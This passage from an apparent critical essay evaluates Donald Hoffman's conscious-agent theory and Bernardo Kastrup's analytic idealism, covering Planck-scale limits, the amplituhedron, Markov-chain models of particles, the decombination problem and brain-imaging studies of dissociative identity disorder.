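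So the results cannot all reveal values that existed before measurement and did not depend on which other measurements were made with them. Kastrup (2019), in *Analytic Idealism*, calls physicalism "arguably irreconcilable" with results like these, insofar as it presupposes physical realism. The results fit his own view, in which physical properties are how the universal mind's activity appears to an alter, because there is no reason to expect appearances to exist before anyone observes them.

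A physicalist can answer that the "context" is an arrangement of instruments. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, the result of a spin measurement depends on the particle's position and how the magnets are set up, not on anyone's experience. Many-worlds physicalists say that the wave function is the physical reality, so they never expected every property to have a definite value. Contextuality therefore refutes the view that every measurement of a physical thing simply reads off an existing value, but it is compatible with other versions of physicalism. Kastrup partly concedes this in his qualification about physical realism, and he says he mentions the experiments only to show that an alternative to physicalism is needed.

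### Measuring very short distances

The case against fundamental space-time comes from combining quantum theory with gravity. To see something small, a physicist needs light or other radiation with a short wavelength, and the energy of the radiation rises as the wavelength falls:

*E* = *hc*/*λ*

Here *h* is Planck's constant, *c* is the speed of light and *λ* is the wavelength. Energy has gravity because it is equivalent to mass. A photon with a wavelength of 10⁻³⁵ metres, close to the Planck length, would have energy equivalent to about a fifth of a milligram of mass. That much mass in so small a region would form a black hole roughly 65 times as wide as the detail the photon was meant to reveal. Using more energy would only make the black hole bigger.

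*Fusions of Consciousness* adds an argument about measuring devices. A device in a room of fixed size needs more parts to become more accurate, and more parts make it heavier, so eventually it too would collapse into a black hole.

Many physicists conclude that space-time is not fundamental. Hoffman and colleagues quote David Gross, who believes that space "for sure, and probably time as well, will be emergent", and Nima Arkani-Hamed, who says that "spacetime is doomed". The measurement limits show that distances below the Planck length have no meaning in existing theories, but they don't prove on their own that space-time is not fundamental, since something could exist that nobody can measure.

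This supports only the weaker claim that space is not fundamental. Temperature is not fundamental either, because it arises from the motion of molecules. But a thermometer still measures something real, and water at 90°C would scald whether or not anyone felt it. If space arises similarly from a deeper structure, the distance between an apple and a table could be a real, large-scale feature of that structure. Hoffman needs the further claim that nothing in objective reality corresponds to distances, and the Planck length gives no reason to believe it.

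These physicists also don't conclude that the deeper structure is conscious. Loop quantum gravity builds space from a network of discrete units of geometry, and causal set theory builds space-time from events ordered by cause and effect. Neither theory describes its basic elements as having experiences. Arkani-Hamed expects space-time and quantum mechanics to emerge together from an unknown structure. *Traces of Consciousness* enthusiastically describes a European project on this kind of geometry, but the project aims for a new mathematical framework for the laws of physics.

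Hoffman acknowledges the gap. In *Dynamics Beyond Spacetime* (2023), he asks what dynamical entities exist beyond space-time, answers "No one knows", and proposes conscious agents as an interpretation. *Fusions of Consciousness* calls the same step a leap. QRI's review, *Reflections on Fusions of Consciousness*, also treats that paper's claims about space-time and about consciousness as separate contributions.

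### Geometry and particle collisions

Hoffman hopes to link his theory to physics through a newer way of calculating what happens when particles collide. Physicists calculate a number called a scattering amplitude for each possible outcome, and its squared size gives the outcome's probability. The usual method adds up diagrams of particles meeting and parting in space-time. This method took hundreds of pages of algebra for collisions in which two gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, turn into four. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula for an important class of such collisions.

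In 2013 Arkani-Hamed and Jaroslav Trnka described a geometric object, the amplituhedron, whose volume gives the amplitude. They defined it without reference to particles moving through space and time. Physicists now call such objects positive geometries.

This is good evidence that the space-time description is not the only way to calculate these amplitudes, and perhaps not the deepest. But the amplituhedron belongs to a simplified theory with extra symmetry, and only some of its results apply to real gluons. Physicists also still use the momenta of the colliding particles as inputs and compare the results with detector measurements. In *You're an 'Avatar in a VR Game,' Scientist Claims* (Dimitropoulos, 2026), Hoffman says of the geometries, "Nobody yet knows what they really are."

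### The 2014 derivation: a particle as a cycle of agents

Hoffman and Prakash first tried to get from agents to physics in 2014. A finite system of agents eventually settles into a repeating pattern, like the pair in the previous section that went through four states and returned to the start. Let *d* be the number of stages in the cycle, *δ* the current stage and *n* the number of steps so far. A theorem from a textbook on Markov chains then gives functions of the form

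*g* = exp[2π*i*(*δ* − *n*)*k*/*d*],

where *k* is a whole number. Each step raises both *δ* and *n* by 1, so *g* keeps the same value as the system moves. Mathematicians call such a function harmonic.

The wave function of a free particle, one with no forces acting on it, has the form

*ψ* = *A* exp[2π*i*(*x*/*λ* − *t*/*T*)],

where *x* is position, *t* is time, *λ* is the wavelength, *T* is the period and *A* is a constant. Hoffman and Prakash match *δ* with position, *n* with time, and *d*/*k* with both the wavelength and the period. They conclude that particles are vibrations of interacting conscious agents.

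The theorem is proved, and the two formulas have the same form. But this similarity cannot establish the proposed matching, because every regular cycle has functions like *g*. The same reasoning would make the cycle of four seasons a particle with a wavelength of four and each season a place, which nobody would accept.

The match also fails for non-relativistic particles, which have mass and move much more slowly than light, although Hoffman and Prakash say it applies to them. When the wavelength of such a particle halves, its period falls to a quarter. In their scheme the wavelength and the period are always the same number, so both would halve, as they do for light. For relativistic particles they offer only a sketch, which assigns the six components of a two-agent system to the six basic directions of an algebra that physicists use for space-time.

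The formulas also describe different things. A particle with a precise wavelength has no definite position, and its wave function spreads the probability evenly over all positions, whereas the agents are always at one definite stage of their cycle.

### Decorated permutations

In 2023 Hoffman and his colleagues tried to connect agents to the new geometry instead. Physicists use decorated permutations to label the diagrams from which they calculate amplitudes. A permutation rearranges a list, and a decorated permutation also records whether each item wraps around the end of the list.

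*Fusions of Consciousness* gives a rule for getting a decorated permutation from any Markov chain. It first sorts the states into communicating classes, which are groups whose members can all eventually lead to one another. For each state, one counts upwards until one has passed every member of its class, and writes down the number reached. After the last state, the count continues from the first, so in a chain with four states, 5 stands for state 1 and 6 for state 2. (There are special rules for states that form a class alone and for states the chain eventually leaves for good.)

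Suppose states 1 and 3 lead to each other, as do 2 and 4. Counting from 1 stops at 3, from 2 at 4, from 3 at 5 and from 4 at 6. The result is [3, 4, 5, 6], which physicists use for collisions that involve four particles.

The rule always gives a decorated permutation, which is a mathematical result. Hoffman and colleagues conjecture the physical claim that a particle is an aspect of the dynamics of a communicating class of agents. The rule gives this conjecture little support, because it depends on whether one state in the chain can lead to another but not on how probable that is. The paper also extends the rule to any network of points and links, so even a map of one-way streets has a decorated permutation.

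According to *Traces of Consciousness*, the theory is false or at best incomplete if any decorated permutation that occurs in physics cannot be found in the agents' dynamics. *Conscious Agents and the Subatomic World* (Hoffman, Prakash and Chattopadhyay, 2023) lists two decorated permutations for five-particle collisions, [3, 4, 5, 6, 7] and [4, 5, 6, 7, 8]. No five-state chain produces either under the published rule.

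The permutation [3, 4, 5, 6, 7] moves every state up two places, so it links 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 back to 1. The rule links only states in the same class, so all five states would have to form one class. But then counting from 1 would continue past 3 to 5, giving [5, 6, 7, 8, 9]. The other permutation fails for the same reason.

Hoffman's group could use larger chains, and *Fusions of Consciousness* suggests that these may also project onto collisions of fewer particles. But taking the trace of a larger chain on five of its states would not help, because the result is itself a five-state chain. The group would need a new rule for getting a five-particle permutation from a larger chain.

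### Mass, spin and momentum

Describing real particles requires masses and spins as well as decorated permutations. Hoffman and colleagues propose that mass corresponds to the chain's entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable its next state is. A chain that always follows the same cycle is perfectly predictable, so it represents a massless particle. They derive spin from the determinant of the table of probabilities, a number between −1 and 1. A determinant of 1 or −1 gives spin 1, 0 gives spin 0, and any other value gives spin ½.

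By these rules, the agent in the previous section that switches between red and green has a mass of about 0.9 and a spin of ½, and so does the thermostat with the same table.

The rules also conflict with known particles. A table of this kind has a determinant of 1 or −1 only if every entry is 0 or 1, which makes its entropy rate zero. The rules therefore imply that every particle with spin 1 has no mass. This is right for photons and gluons, but the W and Z bosons have spin 1 and are more than 80 times as heavy as a proton. The proposal mentions massive bosons as a possible implication of a mathematical subtlety, but does not explain how they would arise.

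The group has also given incompatible rules for momentum. In 2014, and in one part of *Traces of Consciousness*, momentum is inversely proportional to the length of the cycle. In the 2023 proposal, and in another part of *Traces*, it equals the number of states or stages. For the simplest wave, doubling the cycle's length would halve the momentum under the first rule and double it under the second.

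### The proposed test

The 2023 proposal describes a computer experiment that compares agents with measurements of the proton's interior. When experimenters fire electrons at protons, the results depend on what share of the proton's momentum the struck particle carries. Three main quarks dominate when the share is large, while gluons dominate when it is very small. Hoffman and colleagues treat this as a difference in shutter speed, with the smallest shares corresponding to the fastest shutter.

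They would start with a large table of agent probabilities, perhaps with millions of rows, and record short and long samples of its behaviour on selected states. They would then calculate the mass, spin and decorated permutation for each sample and compare the predicted collisions with real ones.

They already see an encouraging trend: short samples represent massless particles and longer ones represent particles with mass, which resembles the change from gluons to quarks. A short sample contains few transitions, so most of the probabilities estimated from it are 0 or 1, which their rules translate into zero mass. In their example, the sequence 1, 2, 1 gives an estimated probability of 1 for moving from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1, although the true probabilities are 0.86 and 0.52. Longer samples give intermediate probabilities and therefore mass. But short samples from almost any random process,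 such as daily changes in the weather, would also give estimates that are mostly 0 or 1.

Even a close numerical match to existing data would be weak evidence by itself. A table with 1,000 states has 999,000 adjustable probabilities, which leaves a lot of room to fit known results. The group also plans a better test. After fitting the existing measurements, it would predict the three-dimensional positions and momenta of quarks and gluons, which physicists plan to measure at a new collider, and compare its predictions with those of standard theory.

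In October 2024 *Traces of Consciousness* reported that computer experiments were under way. By late 2026 the group had published no results from them, and no experiment had tested a new prediction of the theory. The Trace Institute's *A research program for the foundations of reality*, an undated page that cites work from 2026, still describes the recovery of relativity, quantum theory and the Standard Model of particle physics as a conjecture.

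Hoffman and Prakash named two testable predictions in 2014: that physical objects have no causal powers, and that they have no definite position, momentum or spin when nobody observes them. They noted that both are compatible with quantum theory. But Bohmian mechanics, in which unobserved particles have positions, predicts the same experimental results as standard quantum theory, so Bell tests cannot support Hoffman's account over Bohmian mechanics.

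*Traces of Consciousness* acknowledges that even if its mathematics reproduced physics, the result might be a deeper physical theory rather than a theory of consciousness. It answers that the theory is *from* consciousness, because it takes experience as its starting point. This is an interpretation of the equations, but as with the thermostat, the calculations would be the same if nothing they describe had experiences.

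## Kastrup's argument for a single universal consciousness

Kastrup does not try to derive particles from minds, as Hoffman's group does. His main argument compares the leading accounts of how experience relates to matter, and concludes that his own leaves the least unexplained and makes the fewest assumptions. One can reconstruct it from *The Universe in Consciousness* and his dissertation as five premises:

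1. Experience is the only thing anyone knows directly.
2. Matter outside experience is a theoretical posit, which people infer to explain the order in their experiences.
3. Nobody can derive experience from matter as physics describes it.
4. Panpsychists avoid that problem by giving particles experiences, but small subjects cannot combine into a human one.
5. A single universal consciousness can account for all the same facts with the fewest basic kinds of thing.

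Kastrup uses these premises to argue that a single consciousness is the best available explanation. They do not prove that there is only one, since a simple theory can be false.

### Direct knowledge and inference

A modest form of the first premise is hard to deny. A person who sees an apple may be wrong about the apple, but not that something looks red to them. However, they directly know only their own experience, and nothing in it shows that it belongs to a larger mind.

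Most indirect realists would accept the second premise too. In his dissertation, Kastrup adds that every step from experience to abstract theory lowers our confidence, a loss he calls an "epistemic cost". He compares physicalism with the theory that the universe consists of pure information, with nothing that carries it. Many physicalists find that theory absurd, because we know of information only as differences between states of something. Kastrup thinks physicalists make a similar mistake when they explain experience by something that has no experienced qualities. He acknowledges that this argument concerns how confident we can be in a theory, not what exists.

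Positing a universal mind also has an epistemic drawback, because nobody has direct knowledge of the thoughts that supposedly look like a stone. In *On the Plausibility of Idealism* (2017), Kastrup concedes that every theory except solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, must infer something beyond direct experience. He argues that his inference is more modest. He compares it to inferring that the Earth continues past the horizon, and compares the physicalist's to inferring a second, "shadow" Earth of a different kind.

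Other things being equal, it is more modest to extend a familiar kind of thing than to add a new one. But nobody can check the experiences of the universe the way a traveller can check what lies past the horizon. The minds we know best belong to animals with bodies, senses and an evolutionary history, none of which the universal mind had before life began. Kastrup is therefore positing something of a familiar kind but with very unfamiliar properties.

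### Deriving experience from matter

For the third premise, Kastrup relies on the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg, who argues that physics describes things only by how they differ from other things. For example, physicists define positive charge by how its behaviour differs from that of negative charge. Rosenberg then imagines a field of tiny yellow and red dots that looks orange from far away. If someone replaces the red dots with green ones whose wavelength differs from yellow's by the same amount, the field no longer looks orange, although the difference in wavelength and the arrangement of the dots are the same. Rosenberg infers that patterns of difference do not determine what an experience is like.

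The example keeps one difference the same but changes others. Green light and red light affect the eye's three types of colour receptor in different proportions, so the pattern is not the same once it includes the eye. The argument is more convincing without the dots. It seems that someone who had never seen orange could not learn what it looks like even from a complete description of the light, the eye and the brain.

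Some physicalists accept this and say that an experience may still be a brain process, just as water is H₂O even though nobody could discover that by thinking about the word "water". Defenders of Kastrup can reply that we can use chemistry to work out why water flows and boils, but we can't use neuroscience to work out why orange looks the way it does. The third premise therefore describes a serious unsolved problem, but it does not show that physicalism is false.

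Kastrup's own theory has part of the same problem. He describes experiences as patterns of excitation in universal consciousness, and says they are no more separate from it than a dance is from the dancer. He also compares them to particles, which physicists treat as excitations of a field. But by Rosenberg's reasoning, no description of such a pattern would explain why it is the taste of an apple and not a headache. Kastrup can say that the excitation is the experience, and so avoid explaining why there is any experience at all. But like Hoffman, he has not explained why a particular experience has the quality it does.

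### Combining small subjects

The argument against panpsychism comes from Sam Coleman. Suppose one tiny subject sees only blue and another sees only red, and they combine into a larger subject that sees purple. When hydrogen and oxygen atoms form a water molecule, they change but still exist. The two points of view cannot survive in this way, because seeing only blue or only red is incompatible with seeing purple. If they don't survive, it is unclear what they contributed to the new point of view.

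Kastrup also questions the reason for starting with particles. He argues that they are the smallest details in what we perceive, like the pixels of a television picture. A person on television is not made of pixels just because the picture is. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that minds have tiny parts because bodies do, although it does not show that minds lack such parts.

Roelofs (2014) argues in *Combining Minds* that minds can combine, and that a composite subject can share the experiences of its parts if we weaken the rule that each experience belongs to only one subject. Kastrup may need to weaken the same rule, because on his view a person's experiences also occur in the universal mind.

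### Counting basic kinds

The table compares the theories by how many basic kinds of thing or property each requires. The last column gives the main difficulty Kastrup sees in each of the other theories and the difficulty he tries to solve in his own.

| Theory | What is basic | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Matter | How matter could produce experience |
| Dualism | Matter and mind | How minds could affect a physical world that already has sufficient physical causes |
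| Panpsychism | Particles with physical and experiential properties | How small subjects could combine |
| Dual-aspect cosmopsychism | One universe with physical and experiential properties | How one subject could contain many |
| Analytic idealism | Consciousness | How one subject could contain many |

Parsimony favours idealism over the three theories with two kinds of thing, but not over physicalism, which also has only one. The choice between physicalism and idealism therefore depends on the third premise. If experience is a physical process, physicalism is just as parsimonious and does not need a universal mind.

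Kastrup also appeals to quantum entanglement, in which two systems that have interacted can be in a joint state that can't be described as a separate state for each. He argues that if everything inanimate is entangled, the inanimate universe is one indivisible whole. This would count against treating particles as basic, but a physicalist can accept that the universe is indivisible without thinking it is conscious.

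In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem* (2019), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a single cosmic mind the most promising form of idealism, partly because it suits this kind of physics. A single mind also makes space easier to explain. We know of spatial relations within one mind's experience, such as a red patch to the left of a green one, but it is hard to imagine what experience could relate two separate minds in that way. Chalmers does not endorse the theory. He thinks that every position on the mind-body problem is implausible and that idealism is "not greatly less plausible than its main competitors".

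### How one mind becomes many

Kastrup describes the origin of separate minds and the physical world in five steps.

1. Universal consciousness contains experiences that evoke one another, as a smell can evoke a memory and the memory a feeling. Kastrup draws them as a network in which one can get from any experience to any other by following the links.
2. Some links break. A cluster of experiences can still evoke one another but cannot evoke anything outside the cluster. This cluster is an alter. Kastrup compares it to database entries that are missing from the index, which are still in the database although no search will find them.
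3. The broken links form a boundary. Experiences on one side can still affect those on the other, much as feelings that a person has shut out can affect how the person behaves. Kastrup calls this impingement.
4. The alter experiences the impingement as perception. Kastrup likens it to the pattern that forms where two sets of waves meet. Before the first alter, universal consciousness had thoughts but no perceptions.
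5. The alter perceives the thoughts outside all alters as inanimate matter, and perceives other alters as living bodies.

Kastrup argues that perceptions do not feel like the thoughts that cause them because they are coded representations. He supports this with Hoffman's interface theory and mathematical work by Karl Friston and colleagues. In his summary of Friston's work, an organism whose inner states perfectly mirrored its surroundings would have no limit on its internal disorder and would fall apart. To survive, an organism has to compress what it represents. Kastrup notes that this mathematics is compatible with any theory of what the world consists of, so it helps him explain perception but is not evidence for idealism.

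The fifth step also explains why brain activity accompanies experience. When a patient remembers the taste of an apple, the brain activity a surgeon sees is how that memory appears from outside. A blow to the head is how mental activity outside the patient's mind appears when it disrupts the patient's experiences, much as a thought can disrupt an emotion. This account is consistent with the facts about brain damage, but physicalism also predicts them.

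The difference between evoking and impinging is less clear than the mechanism requires. When one person says "apple" and another pictures one, the first person's thought has led to a similar thought in the second. Kastrup would say this happened by impingement, through the speaker's body and the air. But if any influence counted as a link, the network would still connect the two people. To deny that they are connected, Kastrup needs a way to tell associations from other influences without already assuming there are two minds.

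### Why alters look like living bodies

Kastrup argues that separate subjects need real boundaries, which most inanimate objects lack. We can choose whether to count a mug's handle as part of the mug. If spark plugs belong to a car because it cannot run without them, then by the same reasoning so do the fuel, the air and the road. A human body is different, he says, because people perceive only what reaches their skin and other sense organs, and can move their limbs, but not a chair, just by intending to.

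He extends this to all organisms because their behaviour somewhat resembles ours. Some amoebae build symmetrical, vase-shaped shells from grains of sand. All organisms also metabolise, using the same distinctive processes, such as protein folding and cell division. Kastrup concludes that metabolism is what dissociation looks like from outside. He excludes robots and conversational programs because people built them merely to simulate the behaviour of living things. This is a reason to discount their behaviour as evidence of experience, but it does not show that they lack experience.

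The two criteria, control and metabolism, do not cover the same things. The liver metabolises, but a person cannot feel or move it as they can a hand. Kastrup accepts in his dissertation that this poses "some legitimate difficulties", since his theory implies that the activity of the liver, and even of a big toe, is the appearance of some experience. He suggests that we have these experiences but cannot report them, either because they are dissociated from the part of the mind that reports or because we do not know that we are having them. Similarly, he suggests that people may have experiences under general anaesthesia and only forget them afterwards. People do forget dreams, but if a missing report never counts against the theory, it is hard to see what observation could show that a living body part has no experience.

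Metabolism also does not determine how many alters there are. A white blood cell crawls and engulfs food much as an amoeba does. Kastrup counts the amoeba as an alter because it is an organism, but he counts a human being as one alter, not as trillions. He needs the boundary of an individual organism, and we cannot locate that boundary just by knowing that something metabolises.

### Objections about the shared world

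*On the Plausibility of Idealism* answers several standard objections with this mechanism. One objection is that if the world were like a dream, separate people could not all be having the same dream. Kastrup replies that this assumes each body contains a separate dreaming mind, whereas he thinks bodies are appearances within one mind. In his view, the same mental activity surrounds all alters, as one stream surrounds many whirlpools, so two people who look at the same apple see much the same thing.

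Another objection is that if the world were mental, people should be able to change it by wishing. Kastrup replies that people cannot control everything even in their own minds. Nightmares continue against the dreamer's will, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have thoughts they do not want. He argues that we cannot control the activity behind the physical world because it is dissociated from the part of the mind that makes our decisions.

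A third objection is that the universe existed for billions of years before anyone could experience it. Kastrup replies that this assumes biology produces consciousness, which idealists deny. In his view, universal consciousness existed before life, and its activity corresponded to the inanimate universe. But he also says that the physical world is how this activity appears to alters, and that there were no perceptions before the first alter. So on this view, when astronomers describe a star that formed before life, they are describing how mental activity would have looked if anyone had been there to see it.

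All three replies are consistent, and they show that ordinary facts about the world do not refute idealism. But the replies do not support idealism over physicalism, because both theories imply the same facts. Kastrup says idealism is falsifiable because we must discard it if it cannot explain such facts in terms of universal consciousness alone. That is a reasonable standard for a philosophical theory, but meeting it is different from predicting an observation that physicalists do not expect.

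### Why a mind would follow exact laws

When the distance between two electric charges doubles, the force between them falls to a quarter, wherever they are. Thoughts are less regular. The smell of apples may remind someone of a childhood kitchen one day and of nothing the next.

Kastrup replies that human thoughts are unstable because our minds, unlike the universal mind, evolved under natural selection. The universal mind's activity could follow fixed patterns, which he calls archetypes, a term from Carl Jung's psychology for built-in templates of mental life. He compares them to the way a surface's shape limits how it can vibrate. He says physicalists also have to accept some basic laws without explanation, so idealism is no worse off.

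Kastrup is right that both theories leave the basic laws unexplained, but his answer conflicts with his argument for dissociation. In 2018 he treated the human mind as a representative sample of how universal consciousness works, and inferred that its contents evoke one another by association and can dissociate. Yet when he discusses natural law, he warns against attributing human characteristics to universal consciousness. He needs a reason to think that the universal mind resembles ours in being able to dissociate but not in being erratic.

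Chalmers calls a related difficulty the austerity problem. If the cosmic mind's experiences have exactly the structure that physics describes, it seems to do very little thinking, valuing or reasoning, and it is unclear why it should count as a mind. It could have a richer mental life, but the additional experiences would then seem to play no part in producing the physical world. Chalmers suggests one exception, a vastly intelligent being that imagines our universe to learn what would happen in it. That being would have reasons for following exact laws, but the theory would be less simple.

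Kastrup claims only that the universe has raw experience, without the capacity to acquire knowledge or understanding. He accepts that it could not integrate information as a brain does, because signals take too long to cross it.

### Whether the universal mind knows itself

Kastrup also thinks the universal mind is probably not meta-conscious, meaning it does not know that it has experiences and does not act deliberately. His reason is that self-reflective minds appeared only after billions of years of evolution. In a sympathetic critique, *Analytic Idealism and the possibility of a meta-conscious cosmic mind*, Grego (2025) objects that an idealist cannot treat self-reflection as a product of physical evolution, because such evolution is itself only an appearance in consciousness.

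Kastrup's answer, given in an editor's note in the same essay, is that evolution is what certain mental processes look like to dissociated subjects, and that those processes produced individual minds. This removes the contradiction, since an appearance can still show the order in which things happened. But the late arrival of self-reflective organisms shows only when some alters became self-reflective, so it is weak evidence about whether the rest of universal consciousness already was. Kastrup's point about slow signals is a better reason to doubt that it was.

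Grego would rather rely on meditation, prayer, psychedelics and near-death experiences, in which people across many cultures report meeting a self-aware and compassionate consciousness. If dissociation weakens in such states, as Grego supposes, these people may know the universal mind more directly than physicists do. But the people who report this are self-aware themselves, so the self-awareness they describe could be their own.

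### The decombination problem

Suppose Anna is tasting an apple while Ben has a headache. If there is only one consciousness, why does Anna not feel the headache?

Chalmers describes an argument that no cosmic mind could explain this. We can apparently conceive of a cosmic mind that has all its experiences but contains no smaller subjects. If conceiving of such a mind shows that it is possible, then a cosmic mind is not enough to produce Anna and Ben.

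In *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, Miller (2017) argues that one subject cannot be part of another. Miller assumes that a subject's experiences must be unified, meaning that there is something it is like to have them all together, and bounded, meaning that they are not unified in this way with any experience outside the set. Suppose that Anna and Ben are subjects and also parts of a universal subject. If the universal subject has the taste and the headache together, Anna's experiences are not bounded, so she is not a subject. If it does not, its own experiences are not unified, so it is not a subject.

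The argument applies equally to small subjects inside a human one, because the size of the subjects makes no difference. Miller concludes that if panpsychists cannot solve the combination problem, believers in a cosmic mind cannot solve the decombination problem. This threatens Kastrup's argument, because he rejects panpsychism over the combination problem and then has to solve the decombination problem.

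Miller's preferred solution is to specify for whom experiences are unified. The taste and the headache can be unified for the universe but not for Anna, who does not have the headache. Similarly, two notes form a chord for a listener who hears both but not for one who hears only the lower note. But each listener has their own experience of the lower note, whereas Miller's solution requires Anna and the universe to share a single experience of the apple. If that is possible, the solution removes the contradiction, but it does so for panpsychism as well.

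Alternatively, the universal subject might have all the experiences without having them together. Kastrup's broken network suggests something like this, but Miller thinks we cannot imagine being such a subject. It is also unclear what would make it one subject rather than a collection.

Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager suggested treating the problem like the question of how a single basic whole can vary from place to place, as one cloth can be red at one end and green at the other. Miller (2021) argues in *The Decombination Problem for Cosmopsychism is not the Heterogeneity Problem* that the two problems are different and that the solutions to one do not solve the other. Variety alone does not separate subjects, since Anna can see red on her left and green on her right without becoming two people.

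### Explanation or new name

Kastrup answers the decombination problem with dissociation, but he describes its result in two ways. In 2018 he wrote that different alters are different subjects, the view that leads to Miller's contradiction. He also wrote that their separation is an illusion. In *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments* (Kastrup 2020), he described dissociation as "one mind believing itself to be many" and said that this illusion is exactly what idealists need to explain why people believe they are separate subjects.

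On the second description, Anna and Ben are the same subject. Chalmers considers this coherent and worth taking seriously, but points out that it implies Anna is having Ben's headache now, along with the experiences of every other creature, without having access to them. Her beliefs about her own mind are therefore almost completely wrong. Smaller failures of this kind may occur, since people may experience more of a scene than they can report. But besides believing that she has no headache, Anna feels no pain, and a false belief about who she is would not explain that.

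Kastrup thinks he has an advantage over panpsychists because psychiatrists have observed dissociation, while nobody has met two people who merged into a single mind. But simpler organisms, such as yeast cells, can merge. Kastrup regards each living thing as an alter, so when two yeast cells fuse, two alters become one. He could say that the cells were always parts of the same mind and that only the dissociation between them has ended. That is consistent, but his theory then also allows merging, so the fact that people do not merge is weak evidence against panpsychism.

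The observed cases would help Kastrup most if they showed that one mind can contain several subjects at once, because that would answer the claim that this is impossible, even if nobody knew how it happened. Chalmers notes that philosophers disagree about whether patients with several alters contain several subjects or one fragmented subject. A patient also differs from Kastrup's universal mind in many ways. For example, human dissociation is often a reaction to trauma and usually affects memories of a perceived world, while the universal mind had no perceptions before its first alter.

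Kastrup replies to the point about perception by imagining an infant who has never sensed anything but has thoughts and feelings that evoke one another. If some of those links broke, he says, the infant's mind would be dissociated. So by his definition, dissociation requires only that experiences stop evoking one another.

This definition is general enough to apply to the universe, but that generality makes it less of an explanation. Kastrup says Anna cannot feel Ben's headache because the links between their experiences have broken, which is close to restating that she cannot feel it. He does not say what broke the links, or why this first happened when living cells appeared. Broken links also do not always create a new subject. Nobody thinks a memory becomes a separate subject when nothing brings it to mind any more.

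## Dissociative disorders and psychedelic brain imaging

Kastrup explains separate minds by dissociation, so it matters to him that dissociation is real and can leave one person with several centres of experience. His evidence comes from dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, in which a patient seems to switch between personalities with different names, ages and voices. He cites two studies of the disorder in *Could Multiple Personality Disorder Explain Life, the Universe and Everything?*, a 2018 Scientific American article written with the psychotherapist Adam Crabtree and the psychical researcher Edward Kelly. He also has a separate argument against physicalism, based on brain scans of people who have taken psychedelic drugs.

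### A patient who was blind only some of the time

Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel describe a German patient, B. T., in *Sight and blindness in the same person* (2015). She lost her sight after an accident at the age of 20. Her eyes were undamaged, so doctors blamed an injury to the visual part of her brain. Years later she began psychotherapy and showed ten personalities. In the fourth year of treatment, some of them began to see while others stayed blind, and she could switch between sight and blindness within seconds.

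Strasburger and Waldvogel measured her visual evoked potentials, the electrical responses that a flash or pattern produces in the visual cortex. The responses were normal in her seeing states, with a sharp peak about a tenth of a second after each stimulus, and absent in her blind states.

In *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain*, Neuroskeptic (2015) suggests that the patient may have been looking away or blurring her vision. An experienced tester watched her eyes during the measurements, and an infrared eye tracker had monitored them in a similar test when she first went blind. She could still have been defocusing her eyes, which is hard for an observer to notice. Strasburger and Waldvogel reply that only extreme defocusing would hide such large, bright stimuli. Neuroskeptic finds the case remarkable but would want further tests.

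If the result is right, B. T. was not merely claiming to be blind. Strasburger and Waldvogel suggest that her brain blocked visual signals early, perhaps in the thalamus, which relays them from the eyes to the cortex. Healthy brains similarly suppress the image from one eye during squinting. This is an ordinary physicalist explanation, and Kastrup can accept it as a description of how her dissociation looked from outside.

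The case gives less support to Kastrup's claim that dissociated minds can be conscious at the same time. If a seeing personality had gone on seeing while a blind one was in control, one would expect some response in the visual cortex, but there was none. B. T.'s personalities seem to have taken turns seeing.

### Patients and actors

Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues (2014), in *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder*, compared 15 female patients with 15 female actors. After exclusions for movement, sleep and lost data, they analysed 11 patients and 12 actors. A scanner measured blood flow in each woman's brain while she lay with her eyes closed for five minutes in each of two states: an "apparently normal part", which handles daily life and avoids traumatic memories, and an "emotional part", which relives those memories. The actors had read about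 both states, watched a video of a patient switching between them, and practised at least three times.

In the emotional state, the patients had more blood flow in areas involved in bodily sensation, movement and thinking about oneself. In the normal state, they had more in the thalamus. The actors also had more in the thalamus when they played the normal part, but the other differences between their two states were unlike the patients'. The actors showed signs of visual imagery and empathy, which matched how they said they had prepared.

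Kastrup and his co-authors conclude that the disorder is real and has an identifiable "fingerprint" in the brain. The study by Schlumpf and colleagues is too small and its statistics too lenient to establish a fingerprint. They corrected for the number of comparisons between groups and states, but not for the thousands of points in the brain at which they made each comparison, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also always scanned the normal part first, so tiredness or unease in the scanner could have contributed to the difference between states.

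They mainly challenged the sociocognitive model, which holds that suggestion, a tendency to fantasise and role-playing produce the disorder. Schlumpf and colleagues attribute the disorder to severe childhood trauma. They say that no study has shown therapists creating genuine cases, and that patients are not especially prone to fantasy. *Fact or Factitious?* compared 11 patients with 18 women who simulated the two states while listening to accounts of neutral and painful memories. Ten of these women were highly prone to fantasy and eight were not. Neither group reproduced the patients' brain activity and bodily reactions.

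These comparisons are good evidence that the patients were not doing what the actors did. But a person can acquire a belief through suggestion and hold it sincerely. Someone who has come to experience her moods as separate people over many years would probably also differ from an actor who has rehearsed for a few sessions. The patients in the 2014 study were in therapy, had learned to switch on request, and changed state when a researcher addressed a part by name and invited it to "come forward". The experiment could not rule out that suggestion caused their condition, though these facts don't show that it did.

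Trauma itself may explain some of the results. *Functional Neuroimaging in Dissociative Disorders*, a systematic review, describes a related study with groups of the same sizes. The simulators in that study had no history of potentially traumatising events. Traumatised people without multiple personalities would make a better comparison group.

### Are several alters conscious at once?

Kastrup, Crabtree and Kelly say there is "compelling clinical data" that alters can be conscious at the same time. They refer to the long case literature and Crabtree's own writing on it, not to the brain scans. The 2014 study contains a small example of this kind of evidence. After each scan the researchers asked which part had been present, and repeated three scans because a patient reported that an unintended part had taken over or been active alongside the intended one.

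Such reports are hard to interpret. Suppose an alter says on Tuesday that she was watching on Monday while another alter had lunch. She may have been a second subject with experiences of her own. Or there may have been only one subject at lunch, and the alter gained access to the memory later. The report would be the same either way. Better evidence of two subjects would be two personalities independently answering different questions at the same moment, one in speech and one in writing, though a sceptic could still say that one of the answers was unconscious.

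In *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious*, Kastrup argues that mental activity a person cannot report may still be experienced. This removes an objection to simultaneous alters but provides no evidence for them.

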